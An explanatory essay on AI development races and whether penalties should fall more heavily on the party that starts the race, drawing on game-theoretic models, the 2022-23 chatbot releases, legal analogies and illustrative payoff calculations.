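# Penalising whoever starts a race to deploy a risky technology

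## Races to deploy risky technologies, and the proposal to penalise whoever starts them

A technology race is a competition in which companies or states each gain by deploying a new technology first. Most such races do little harm, and buyers often benefit from them. They become a matter for public policy when moving faster means being less safe and a failure would hurt everyone, including careful competitors. Each competitor then has a reason to cut its testing short, and another reason if it expects the others to do the same.

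Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current example. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes signs of the pressure to win, including a White House plan of July 2025 that stresses national leadership in AI and Sergey Brin's push for Google's AI team to work 60-hour weeks. Many of the people in the race also think it is dangerous. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival firms soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists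 signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). One obstacle, and the starting point of Fudenberg and Koh's paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is that a firm that holds back has no assurance that its competitors will do the same.

One remedy is to penalise racing. A regulator could fine a company that deploys too early, or withdraw its licence. The members of a treaty could cut a state off from advanced chips or from trade. A uniform penalty is the same for every party that races, whoever began. An initiator-heavy penalty is larger for the party that first departs from the safe pace (the initiator) than for a party that departs from it only because another already has (the responder), and the responder may face no penalty at all. The law of self-defence has long made a similar distinction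 between the person who strikes first and the person who strikes back.

No published study of AI competition appears to test the unequal rule. But there are several models of why races happen, which matter here because a penalty has to act on whatever drives the race.

### Temptation and fear

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two situations that can look the same from outside. In both, two parties each decide whether to hold (keep to the safe pace) or to race, without knowing what the other has decided. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a party, taking into account everything it cares about, including its share of any danger. A party's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other party does. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other,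 so that neither party would gain by changing only its own choice.

The table shows the payoffs of one party. The other party's payoffs are the mirror image.

| This party | The other party | Payoff if the shared risk is small | Payoff if the shared risk is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | 6 | 6 |
| races | holds | 7 | 5 |
| holds | races | 3 | 1 |
| races | races | 5 | 3 |

When the risk is small, each party does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other holds, racing gives a payoff of 7 instead of 6, and if the other races, it gives 5 instead of 3. Both parties therefore race and get 5 each, although they would each get 6 if both held. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its only Nash equilibrium.

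When the risk is large, each party does best to hold if the other holds (6 against 5), but still does best to race if the other races (3 against 1). This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Both parties holding is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. If each is confident that the other will hold, both hold and neither wants to cheat. If each suspects that the other will race, both race.

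A penalty would serve a different purpose in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because a party that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing. The penalty has to reduce the payoff for racing alone from 7 to below the 6 that each party gets when both hold back. In the assurance game, neither party wants to race unless it fears the other will, so a penalty is useful to the extent that it convinces each party that the other won't start. Inspection or open records might also do that.

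### How large the risk has to be

The table uses the model of Abraham and colleagues, with illustrative numbers in place of their letters. Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less weight to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, the expected benefits of developing the technology and spreading it through the economy. The other receives B, a second-mover prize from adopting AGI once the winner has built it. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which represents misuse of AGI, loss of control over it, or a conflict between great powers.

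Racing against a country that holds raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, and what the racer gains by winning is the gap between the two prizes. It also brings the shared cost into being. So a country that expects restraint from its rival will race if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Abraham and colleagues show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma when this inequality holds, and an assurance game (they say "coordination game") when c is the larger side. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left-hand side is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the shared cost c is below 2 and an assurance game when it is above 2. The table's first column of payoffs uses c = 1 and the second uses c = 3.

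Under the formula, other changes could also move a race from one game to the other. If racing gave less of an advantage, so that the slower country still won 40% of the time, the threshold would fall from 2 to 0.8. If the runner-up's prize rose from 2 to 6, the threshold would fall from 2 to 1. Sharing the benefits of AGI more widely would therefore lower the threshold, while a penalty on racing acts on the other side of the same inequality.

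Once the rival has begun to race, c no longer affects the second country's choice, because the cost falls on both countries whatever the second one does. The second country therefore looks only at its odds of winning, and racing gives it 2 more than holding at any value of c. Abraham and colleagues note that in all the games they analyse, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too. Although they do not dwell on it, the first country to leave the safe pace creates all of the danger in their model, since a rival that follows adds none.

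That difference depends on one accelerating country being enough to produce the full risk, an assumption the RAND report lists as open to change. Suppose instead that a second racer lowers both sides' payoffs by a further d. With the same illustrative figures, the country left behind gains by joining the race only if d is below 2. Above that, it does better to stay slow, so its threat to respond is not credible. The case for leniency towards responders therefore depends partly on how much a second racer adds to the danger, which RAND's model does not determine.

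Two other simplifications in the model matter for penalties. Both countries hold the same view of the risk and the prize, and they move at the same time, so neither starts the race. RAND uses "first mover" to mean the country that reaches AGI first, not the country that started the race.

### The crossover argument

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong by a writer who teaches philosophy, is about how likely a catastrophe must be before an AI race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. It responds to two pessimists. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that arms control would be extremely unstable around the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and too rewarding. In 2026, Hunter Ash argued that deterrence works for nuclear weapons because a state can own them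 without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence amounts to firing it. Ash argued that a side that discovers its rival's secret project only after the superintelligence is built has nothing left to retaliate with. In Ash's view, restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom well above 50%.

The reply is a calculation in which W is the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, and losing to such an AI is exactly as bad as winning is good. D is the (negative) value of catastrophe, and q is the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. If neither side builds, both get zero. A side that builds alone is certain to win, and gets W with probability 1 − q and D with probability q. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the values of victory and defeat cancel out, leaving only the expected value of catastrophe, q × D.

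Building against a rival that holds is then worth more than zero only while q is below the crossover, W/(W + |D|). If catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 50%, Ash's figure. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, it is 10%, and if 99 times as bad, 1%. Above the crossover the race is an assurance game, and an agreement not to build can in principle last without punishment, since neither side would want to break it once sure the other would keep it. According to the post, the difficulty lies in verification and assurance. Its author adds that Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of catastrophe of 10% or more.

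As in RAND's model, and for the same reason, the best reply to a rival that builds is always to build too, unless doom is certain. The post assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so the loser's project adds no danger of its own.

One commenter on the post pointed out that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad, to someone who counts all the resources a spacefaring civilisation could reach and use. The commenter thought real decision-makers do not reason that way, but that self-interest could lead them to the same conclusion, since for an ageing leader, superintelligence soon might mean the difference between dying and living more or less indefinitely. The author replied that most people in government do not take life extension into account, but granted that heads of AI companies very well might. This concession is serious because the 10% figure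 depends wholly on the ratio of nine to one, and if the people who decide see the stakes as even, the crossover returns to 50%.

The same commenter doubted that losing would be so terrible, since a victorious rival would probably not wipe out the losers and might share most of their values. The author could reply that the crossover does not depend on the value of losing. If losing is less bad than winning is good, the only change is that both sides prefer a race to a mutual pause when the risk is very low, so neither would want a penalty to preserve the pause. Another reader proposed a game in which any building dooms everyone. In the author's model that happens only when doom is certain, but the author agreed that the proposed game could cover more cases if a loser's uncontrolled AI could also cause the catastrophe. Holding would then be the best choice whatever the rival did. This is the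 same weak point as in RAND's model.

The calculation also leaves out the effect behind the worry about races, which is that pressure to build raises the probability q. It uses the same q for a side that builds alone and a side that builds under pressure. A lone builder could take its time, and if that lowered q, building alone would look more attractive and the race would move back towards a prisoner's dilemma. It is just as reasonable to adjust the calculation in the other direction. If both sides could expect a safe AGI later by waiting, holding would be worth more than zero and the crossover would be lower.

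Differences of opinion matter more than either adjustment. Suppose both sides think catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts its probability at 5% and the other at 20%. Under the post's payoffs, the first side gains by building whatever the other does. The second would hold off if the first did, but since the first will build, the second builds too, so one optimistic side is enough to start the race. The post does not discuss this case, which is the best fit for a penalty that falls mainly on the initiator, because only the first side needs deterring.

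### More competitors

In the early formal model of an AI race, the race is dangerous even without such an optimist. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of one minus the winner's safety level. Teams also differ from profit-seekers in their "enmity", which ranges from indifference about who wins to the view that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

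When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the outcome depends on the number of teams and the enmity between them. With enmity at its maximum and capability spread evenly between 0 and 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. If the enmity between two teams is halved, both take full precautions. (These figures apply the published formulas to one set of values.) Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by the effect of information. If two teams with maximum enmity and the same spread of capability know their own capability, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. Any penalty for racing requires someone to monitor the teams. The danger in this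 model comes from knowing what rivals can do, not how carefully they are doing it, but an inspector who reports on the teams' safety will find it hard to avoid revealing their capability.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) replace teams of given capability with firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of doom, given that somebody reaches AGI, rises. They also find a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, and above which they race even though the expected value of achieving it is negative.

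That last result can occur even if every firm calculates correctly. A firm that drops out is still exposed to a catastrophe that another firm causes, so it gives up the chance of the prize and avoids little of the danger. As Dziuda told UChicago News for its article *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating deployment as an investment whose timing firms choose. It calls the conditions under which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible at an expected loss the "suicide region".

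Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm which can credibly commit to a slower and safer course may lead its competitors to slow down too, to everyone's benefit. Haste presumably spreads in the same way, so the firm that speeds up first does harm beyond its own contribution to the risk, because it draws the others after it. This is a reason to give it a larger penalty. But they also find that in a crowded market above the critical size, every firm races because the others do. Each can sincerely call itself a responder, and there may be no initiator to penalise.

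The remedies that economists consider, which include merging competitors, regulating resources, commitment devices, and a cautious public project that enters the race, do not depend on identifying who started it. A cap on resources is not always safe. In a market with few firms, giving each firm more resources can improve safety, since it then has room to pursue safety and still compete.

Fudenberg and Koh observe that the 2013 and 2026 models are static, because every competitor decides only once. RAND's one-shot game and the crossover calculation are static too. All four can explain why parties race, but none includes a party that sees another start and then decides what to do. Only in that situation does an unequal penalty differ from an equal one.

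### Three rules

Without a penalty, only the shared danger and each other's likely reaction restrain the parties. In the first column of the table, a party that races while the other holds gets 7. If the other party can see the start and respond at once, the initiator will end up with 5, which is less than the 6 it had by holding. The expectation of a response therefore partly substitutes for a penalty, even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as the response is quick and the initiator's head start (the advantage it keeps after the other side has responded) is small.

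A uniform penalty makes racing less attractive to everyone, including the party whose threat to respond deters others from starting. If the responder has less to gain from racing than the initiator does, some penalties may be too small to stop the initiator but large enough to stop the response. The initiator would then race unopposed. A penalty that falls mainly on the initiator still discourages starting, but penalises the response lightly or not at all. It also makes holding back less risky, because a party that holds back and then finds itself in a race can limit its loss with little or no added penalty. This could matter a lot in an assurance game, where parties race because they fear that others will.

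A uniform penalty that was certain and large enough would keep every party at the safe pace, so no one would need protection for responding to a race that someone else started. The case for unequal penalties therefore applies only when penalties come too late or too seldom, or are too small relative to the prize. Such penalties are likely when the prize is AGI, but the size needed for each kind of penalty has to be calculated, because first impressions are unreliable.

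The first objection is that the initiator is hard to identify, since every party will claim to have been provoked. Because the rule lets responders race too, a party that expects to pass for a responder may act on thin evidence that its rival has moved. Where a second racer adds to the danger, each excused response makes a catastrophe more likely, so the rule works well if it prevents races and badly if it doesn't. With five firms, one would face the heavy penalty and the other four could race under a lighter one, in just the kind of market that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find most dangerous. Ash's argument about secret projects is more fundamental. If a party can finish before anyone notices that it has begun, nobody can respond, and leniency towards responders deters nothing. The rule then only fines the winner of the race, who may by then be able to refuse to pay.

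## What counts as starting a race

A penalty that falls most heavily on the initiator requires someone to decide who the initiator was. Defining the initiator as the party that first departs from the safe pace leaves open what that pace is and which acts count as departing from it. A company can depart by skipping tests, releasing a product early, or starting a secret project. At least four tests are possible: the initiator could be the party that first moved, first broke an agreed limit, first left its rivals no real choice but to respond, or first intended a race. No published work on AI appears to compare these tests.

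### Four tests

The timing test needs only dates. If the departure is a public release, a regulator can take the date from the company's announcement, but if it is the start of a development project, the regulator needs the company's internal records. The test also treats being early as the offence, so a company that released a well-tested product first would take the blame for whatever its rivals did to catch up. And because open projects are easier to date than secret ones, regulators will tend to wrongly blame the companies that hid the least.

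Under the breach test, the initiator is the first party to break a rule that everyone knew beforehand, such as a minimum period of outside testing before release or a cap on the computing power used to train a model. The evidence is the text of the rule and a measurement of what the company did. Motives don't matter, and neither does the rival's account of how threatened it felt. The test would wrongly blame a company that broke a badly drafted rule without endangering anyone. It would also let off a company that found a dangerous shortcut the drafters hadn't foreseen, and any competitor that never accepted the rule.

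The forced-response test comes closest to capturing what seems wrong with starting a race, which is dragging others in. But it is very hard to apply, because it depends on what the rival would have done otherwise, and the main source of evidence is the rival, which has a strong incentive to say it had no choice. A company whose safe and popular product makes its competitors panic may also count as having started a race under this test. The test can also miss a dangerous racer. In the variation on RAND's model in which a second racer adds a lot of danger, the country left behind does better to stay slow. The country that races alone then creates all of the danger, but nobody counts as the initiator because no one was forced to respond.

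The intent test requires evidence of a state of mind, such as emails, board minutes and spending plans. A court can order a company to hand these over, but a state cannot order its rival to. In October 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a brief on how governments and companies could show and judge intentions in AI. It recommends costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. A company could promise publicly to test its models, pay for testing facilities in advance, or accept continuing checks on how it uses its chips. Such signals make a promise of restraint easier to believe, but they are less useful for proving that someone intended a race, because a company that sends none may be small or secretive. The intent test would also wrongly blame people who boast and let off those who start a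 race through carelessness. If penalties depended on it, companies would learn to write less down.

### Hard cases

The table applies the four tests to disputes between two companies, A and B. It assumes that a published limit on safety exists.

| What happened | First in time | First to breach the limit | First to force a response | First to intend a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both breach the limit in the same week, neither knowing about the other | Whichever was earlier, perhaps by hours | Whichever was earlier, perhaps by hours | Nobody | Whichever planned it earlier |
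| A breaches it secretly in January; B breaches it openly in March, unaware of A | A, once discovered | A, once discovered | Nobody | Whichever planned it earlier |
| A is ahead without cutting safety; B breaches the limit to catch up | A | B | A | Unclear |
| A breaches it because A expects B to | A | A | A, if B has to respond | Unclear |
| A provokes B into a breach | B | B | A | A |
| A and B take turns cutting safety a little | Whichever cut first | Whichever crosses the limit | Nobody | Unclear |

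The disputes over simultaneous moves and secret work have the same solution. To respond to something, a party has to know about it. A company that exceeded the limit before it had any evidence of a rival's breach was therefore not responding, even if the rival moved first. If both moved in the same week without knowing about each other, both are initiators, and it doesn't matter who was a few hours earlier. In the secret work case, A is an initiator from January, but so is B. Otherwise B could learn of A's project in June and claim to have been a responder all along. A regulator would still have to establish what B knew in March, and B may say it had heard rumours, which will turn out to have been true. To avoid this problem, the regulator could count only evidence that B gave it before B moved.

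A company that is ahead may still be keeping to the safe pace. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a big enough lead can take full precautions and still win. Under the timing and forced-response tests, being ahead is wrongly counted as being unsafe. The breach test avoids this if the limit concerns safety measures, but if the limit is a ceiling on capability, A could exceed it with an excellent safety record. Whether blaming A would then be unfair depends on the reason for the ceiling. If nobody knows how to make more capable systems safe, A's record with weaker ones does little to excuse exceeding it.

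A party that moves first because it expects its rival to move is a more serious problem, because that fear is the main reason to race in an assurance game. Mateusz, writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, discusses the example of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission had cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to develop AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz thinks that China's leaders, as of early 2025, were mostly interested in particular applications of AI, and that the American programme could start the race it was meant to respond to. Advocates of racing more often claim that China would race whatever the United States did.

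If expecting a rival to race were an excuse for racing, both sides could use it and neither would count as the initiator. The breach test therefore has to ignore expectations, which is hard on a party whose fear was justified. Since a party that waits for proof may wait too long, it would need some other protection, such as a right to demand an inspection at short notice.

The breach test gives the wrong answer when one company provokes another into breaching first. A company could leak a false release date, wait for its rival to rush out a product, and then race under the lighter penalty for responders. The rules could forbid misleading statements about release plans, which would make the leak itself a breach. They probably shouldn't cover honest provocations, such as hiring away a rival's staff or announcing a cheap and safe product, and could not easily do so.

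Suppose two companies each test a new model for 90 days before releasing it. A cuts its testing to 80 days, B to 70, A to 60 and B to 50, with every cut after the first a response to the one before. If the published minimum is 60 days, B counts as the initiator because it was the first to go below the minimum, although A made the first cut and both have made two. This is arbitrary, but both companies knew what the minimum was. The limit has to apply to the total length of testing, because neither company would have broken a rule against cutting more than 20 days at a time.

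### The chatbot releases of 2022 and 2023

Several of these difficulties came up together when chatbots first reached a mass market. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, Google's sister company DeepMind had decided for security reasons not to release its chatbot Sparrow, and Google was trying out another, LaMDA, in a test environment.

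In January 2023 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported, based on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees, pressure to move faster that could sweep safety concerns aside. Google had declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of potential harms. It also told one of its AI teams to prioritise a response to ChatGPT, according to an internal memo mentioned in Fortune (2023).

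On Tuesday 7 February 2023, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine Bing with ChatGPT-like technology built in (O'Brien 2023, *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences and societal norms'*). Google had published a blog post about its own chatbot, Bard, hours earlier (Olson, *Microsoft, Google risking a lot in chatbot-search race*). That week Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told The Verge that he hoped Google would "come out and show that they can dance", and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Bove (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*, also quotes him telling CBS that "it's a new race".

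Google released Bard to the public in March. The blog post *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* quotes a New York Times report that two Google employees whose job was to review AI products tried to stop the launch because they believed Bard generated inaccurate and dangerous statements. Ten months earlier, before ChatGPT came out, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had raised similar concerns about a planned chatbot.

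If the first company to act started the race, the answer depends on which act counts. By date of public release, it was OpenAI. If having a working chatbot counts as the start, Google has a claim, since it was testing LaMDA before ChatGPT appeared. For chatbots in search, the New York Times put Microsoft first because it compared Microsoft's event with Bard's release. Olson compared the event with Google's announcement and put Google a few hours ahead.

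Defining the initiator as the **first to breach a limit** identifies no one in this case, because the companies had agreed no limit on releasing chatbots. If each company's own guidelines counted as its limit, the companies reacting to ChatGPT could perversely become the initiators, while a company with no guidelines could never be one. The New York Times found, from internal documents and 15 current and former employees, that ChatGPT's success had made Microsoft and Google more willing to take risks with their ethical guidelines.

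If starting a race means being the first to force a response, OpenAI is the obvious candidate. According to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, ChatGPT's release "probably pushed others to deployment". But Google probably still had a choice. Bove gives its share of the search market as about 93% and Bing's as slightly over 3%, so Google could probably have survived a few months of waiting. Its hurried response was also expensive. Bard made a factual error in a promotional video, and Google's market value fell by over $100 billion. However, investors who were that nervous about Google's position in AI might not have tolerated a delay.

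If starting a race means being the first to intend one, then on public statements alone Microsoft started it, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI's launch post (2022) describes ChatGPT as a research release meant to gather users' feedback, and mentions no competitor. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, written three years later, says OpenAI started an arms race "accidentally". A launch post is poor evidence, though, since a company that wanted a race would have little reason to announce it there. Nadella's remark is also poor evidence, because he was promoting a product far behind Google's and wanted to sound like a challenger, and competition policy usually favours such challenges from small rivals. Later in the year he called his challenge "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

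In an internal email, Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term "just because they got started first". The email is good evidence that a senior person at Microsoft put speed first, but it is little help in deciding who started the race, because the New York Times dates it to the month before its report, after Microsoft had launched the new Bing.

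All of this treats OpenAI and Microsoft as separate parties. Microsoft had invested about $3 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and had just announced a deal worth another $10 billion. If a regulator counted them as one party, ChatGPT and Bing would be two steps by the same initiator, and most of the disagreement between the tests would disappear. If it counted them separately, Microsoft could claim to be responding to a product it had helped fund.

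The roles also changed over time. In December 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared a "code red" of his own over Google's Gemini. Fortune (2025) describes a memo in which he said OpenAI would release a new model the following week. Google could hardly have kept citing ChatGPT as its excuse for three years, so the lighter treatment of responders would need a time limit.

### Whether the initiator deserves more blame

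The fairness argument for unequal penalties has three premises: the initiator had a free choice, the responder acted under pressure, and pressure lessens blame. The conclusion is that the responder deserves a lighter penalty.

The objection to the first premise is that initiators are under pressure too, since they have investors to satisfy and may fear that a rival is about to move. The illustrative payoffs in the first section allow a rough comparison of these pressures. Joining a race gains a party 2 whether the shared risk is small or large. Starting one gains 1 if the risk is small, so both parties are under pressure, but the responder has twice as much to gain. If the risk is large, starting a race against a rival that holds loses 1, so an initiator that expected its rival to hold cannot claim that it was under such pressure. But an initiator that moves when the risk is large has usually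 done so because it did not expect its rival to hold.

The responder may have had other options, such as complaining to a regulator or accepting some loss of business for a while. It may also have wanted to race anyway and welcomed the excuse. In criminal law, duress generally means a threat of death or serious injury, and a fall in market share is much less serious. The premise that the responder was under pressure is more convincing for a state that believes its survival is at stake, although such a state may also be the most likely to exaggerate the threat.

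The main objection is to the idea that pressure lessens blame. It may lessen the responder's blame towards the initiator, which can hardly complain that its rival reacted. But the responder also imposes a risk on third parties, who provoked no one. English law does not accept duress as a defence to murder, even for someone who had good reason to fear for their own life. The objection is more serious the more danger the second racer adds. In RAND's model it adds none, so the response leaves bystanders no worse off. In the chatbot case, the two Google reviewers were worried about the statements Google's own product would make, which added to whatever Bing produced.

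Fairness therefore supports a reduced penalty for a responder that had few alternatives and added little danger, but not an exemption for every responder. Someone who favours exempting them all has to argue that doing so prevents races, which is a claim about incentives rather than fairness.

### Self-defence and street racing

Two legal doctrines deal with people who join in something dangerous that another person started, and they reach opposite results. Under the initial-aggressor rule in American criminal law, a person who starts a fight generally loses the right to claim self-defence in it. The aggressor can regain that right by withdrawing, which means stopping and making it clear to the other person that the fight is over. The details vary between states, but insults alone do not usually make someone an aggressor, so a court applying this rule would probably not have held Nadella's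 remark about dancing against him.

Including the right to withdraw in a penalty for racing would give the initiator a reason to stop. A company could take its product off the market, restore the tests it had skipped and let inspectors confirm this. A rival that kept racing would then face the heavier penalty. But withdrawal is harder with a technology than in a fist fight, because the company keeps what it has learned, and if it has published the model itself, nobody can recall the copies.

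Self-defence allows force against the attacker. Releasing an unsafe product in response to a rival's is different because it does not stop the rival's product, and most of the people it endangers are bystanders.

Street racing endangers bystanders in the same way. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), two young coworkers, Ronald Bierczynski and Robert Race, were driving to work in separate cars. Cecil Rogers, driving the other way with his daughter, testified that he saw them coming down a hill almost side by side at 55 or 60 miles an hour, where the limit was 25. Race swerved back behind Bierczynski, lost control and slid about 300 feet into Rogers's stopped car. Bierczynski had stayed in his own lane and stopped about 35 feet short of the crash. He argued on appeal that he had not caused the collision.

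The court upheld the verdict against both drivers. It held that everyone who takes part in a race on a public road is generally liable for any injury to a non-participant, whichever car causes it, and cited the principle that each racer has "induced and encouraged" the other's wrongdoing. The court did not consider who had started the race. It also counted a driver as racing if he deliberately kept up an excessive speed to stop another from passing, which is much like a company speeding up only to protect its lead.

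Courts elsewhere had already applied the same principle. In *Haddock v. Stewart* (1963), a Maryland court quoted a version of it that makes racers liable even to an injured passenger in one of the cars. The Delaware court later repeated its rule in *Wyatt v. Clendaniel*.

The street-racing cases do not rule out a heavier penalty for the initiator, because they concern compensation. They entitle the victim to recover from any of the racers, but leave open how severely the state should punish each one. Rogers had brought criminal charges against Race and not against Bierczynski, and the court saw no reason for the civil jury to hear about it. A law on AI could likewise make every company that races fully liable to the people it helps to injure, and add a fine that is larger for the initiator. Leniency toward a responder would then not reduce bystanders' compensation, at least for accidents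 small enough for the companies to cover. Compensation is of no use after a catastrophe that bankrupts the companies or kills the claimants.

The case also gives a hint about which test to use. Both drivers denied that they had been racing, and that question went to the state's highest court. Bierczynski admitted driving at 45 miles an hour and did not dispute that this broke the speed limit.

### The need for a published limit

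Breach of a published limit is the most workable of the four tests. With the knowledge condition added, an initiator is any party that exceeds the limit before it has evidence that another party has done so, and there can be more than one. A responder exceeds the limit after it has such evidence and within a set time. Whoever applies this definition will still make mistakes. Governments have disputed who resumed nuclear testing, and competition authorities have to work out who instigated a cartel. The chance of naming the wrong party affects how unequal the penalties should be.

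The test works only if a limit already exists. There was none in November 2022, so the penalty could not have applied to the chatbot releases. By September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly saw a race that they could not safely slow on their own, and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field. A penalty for breaking a limit might make companies more willing to accept one, since each would have less reason to fear that the others will cheat. But somebody still has to choose the limit, and every company will prefer one that its rivals are closer to breaking.

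The level of the limit also matters. If it is so strict that everyone breaks it within weeks, being the first to break it is weak evidence of having caused the race. If it is too loose, much of the race can take place without anyone breaking it. With a minimum of 60 days, both companies in the testing example could have cut their testing by a third, each in response to the other, without either being an initiator.

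## How an unequal penalty changes the choice to start or to respond

A penalty on everyone who races also falls on a party that races only in response, even though the prospect of that response might have discouraged the first party from starting. A small example can show how much this matters for penalties of different sizes. Its payoffs are illustrative, and the thresholds derived from them are new calculations, not published findings.

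Two companies, A and B, are keeping to the safe pace when A gets a chance to race. B will see whether A takes it, and can then race too.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 | 3 |
| A races and B holds | 6 | 0 |
| A races and B responds | 4 | 1 |
| Both start at the same moment | 2.5 | 2.5 |

B gets less than A in a contested race because A has a head start. Penalties are in the same units as the payoffs and are adjusted for the chance of escaping them, so a fine of 4 that a regulator collects half the time counts as 2.

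### When the rival can see the start

We can predict what A will do by working backwards from B's choice. If A has raced and there is no penalty, B gets 1 by responding and 0 by holding, so B responds. A can foresee that this response will reduce its payoff from 6 to 4, but 4 is still more than the 3 it gets if both hold, so A starts.

Suppose a regulator fines every company that races the same amount. If the fine is below 1, B is still willing to respond, but A still gets more than 3 by starting. Above 1, the fine would deter A if B still responded, but B now does better to hold, so A races alone and gets 6 minus the fine. A prefers to hold only if the fine is above 3.

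If only the initiator pays the fine, B responds regardless of its size. A then gets 4 minus the fine, so any fine above 1 deters A.

| Fine | Same fine for every racer | Fine on the initiator only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A starts, B responds, A gets 3.5 | A starts, B responds, A gets 3.5 |
| 0.9 | A starts, B responds, A gets 3.1 | A starts, B responds, A gets 3.1 |
| 1.1 | A races alone and gets 4.9 | Both hold |
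| 2.9 | A races alone and gets 3.1 | Both hold |
| 3.1 | Both hold | Both hold |

Raising the uniform fine from 0.9 to 1.1 increases A's payoff from 3.1 to 4.9. A pays 0.2 more, but the higher fine deters its rival, whose racing had reduced A's payoff by 2. A therefore has more reason to start than it had with no fine, when its payoff was 4. A regulator that judged the fine by the number of companies racing would think the increase had worked, since that number falls from two to one.

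In general, a penalty that relies on the rival's response has to meet two conditions:

responder's penalty < responder's payoff in a contested race − lone holder's payoff

initiator's penalty > initiator's payoff in a contested race − payoff when both hold

If the responder's penalty is low enough, the response is credible, and if the initiator's is high enough, starting a race that the rival will join leaves the initiator worse off than not starting. In the example both right-hand sides equal 1. The responder can still be fined. A fine of 2 for the initiator and 0.5 for the responder would work, because B would still get 0.5 by responding and A would get only 2 by starting.

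A uniform penalty can sometimes meet both conditions too. If B's payoff in a contested race were 1.5 instead of 1, uniform fines between 1 and 1.5 would deter A, fines between 1.5 and 3 would not, and fines above 3 would deter A again. No moderate uniform fine works in the original example only because its two thresholds are equal.

### How much the response is worth

The initiator-only fine can be 2 lower than the uniform fine because A loses 2 when B responds. Since B is not fined for responding, A still faces that loss, and the fine has to supply only the rest of the deterrent. If B's response did not harm A, the initiator-only fine would have to be as large as the uniform one.

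*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the AGI race is like this. In a nuclear standoff, each side can safely wait as long as it could still strike back, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the paper's model of AGI, the leader ends up dominating the second mover completely, so the second mover cannot strike back, and a worse disaster doesn't discourage deployment. In the example, A would then get 6 whether or not B responded, and the initiator-only fine would have to exceed 3, like the uniform one.

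The value of a response may depend mostly on how soon it comes. If B discovers the start in time with probability s, and can do nothing otherwise, the initiator-only fine has to exceed 3 − 2s to deter a start. This threshold is 1 if discovery is certain, 2 if the odds are even, and 3 if the project is perfectly secret.

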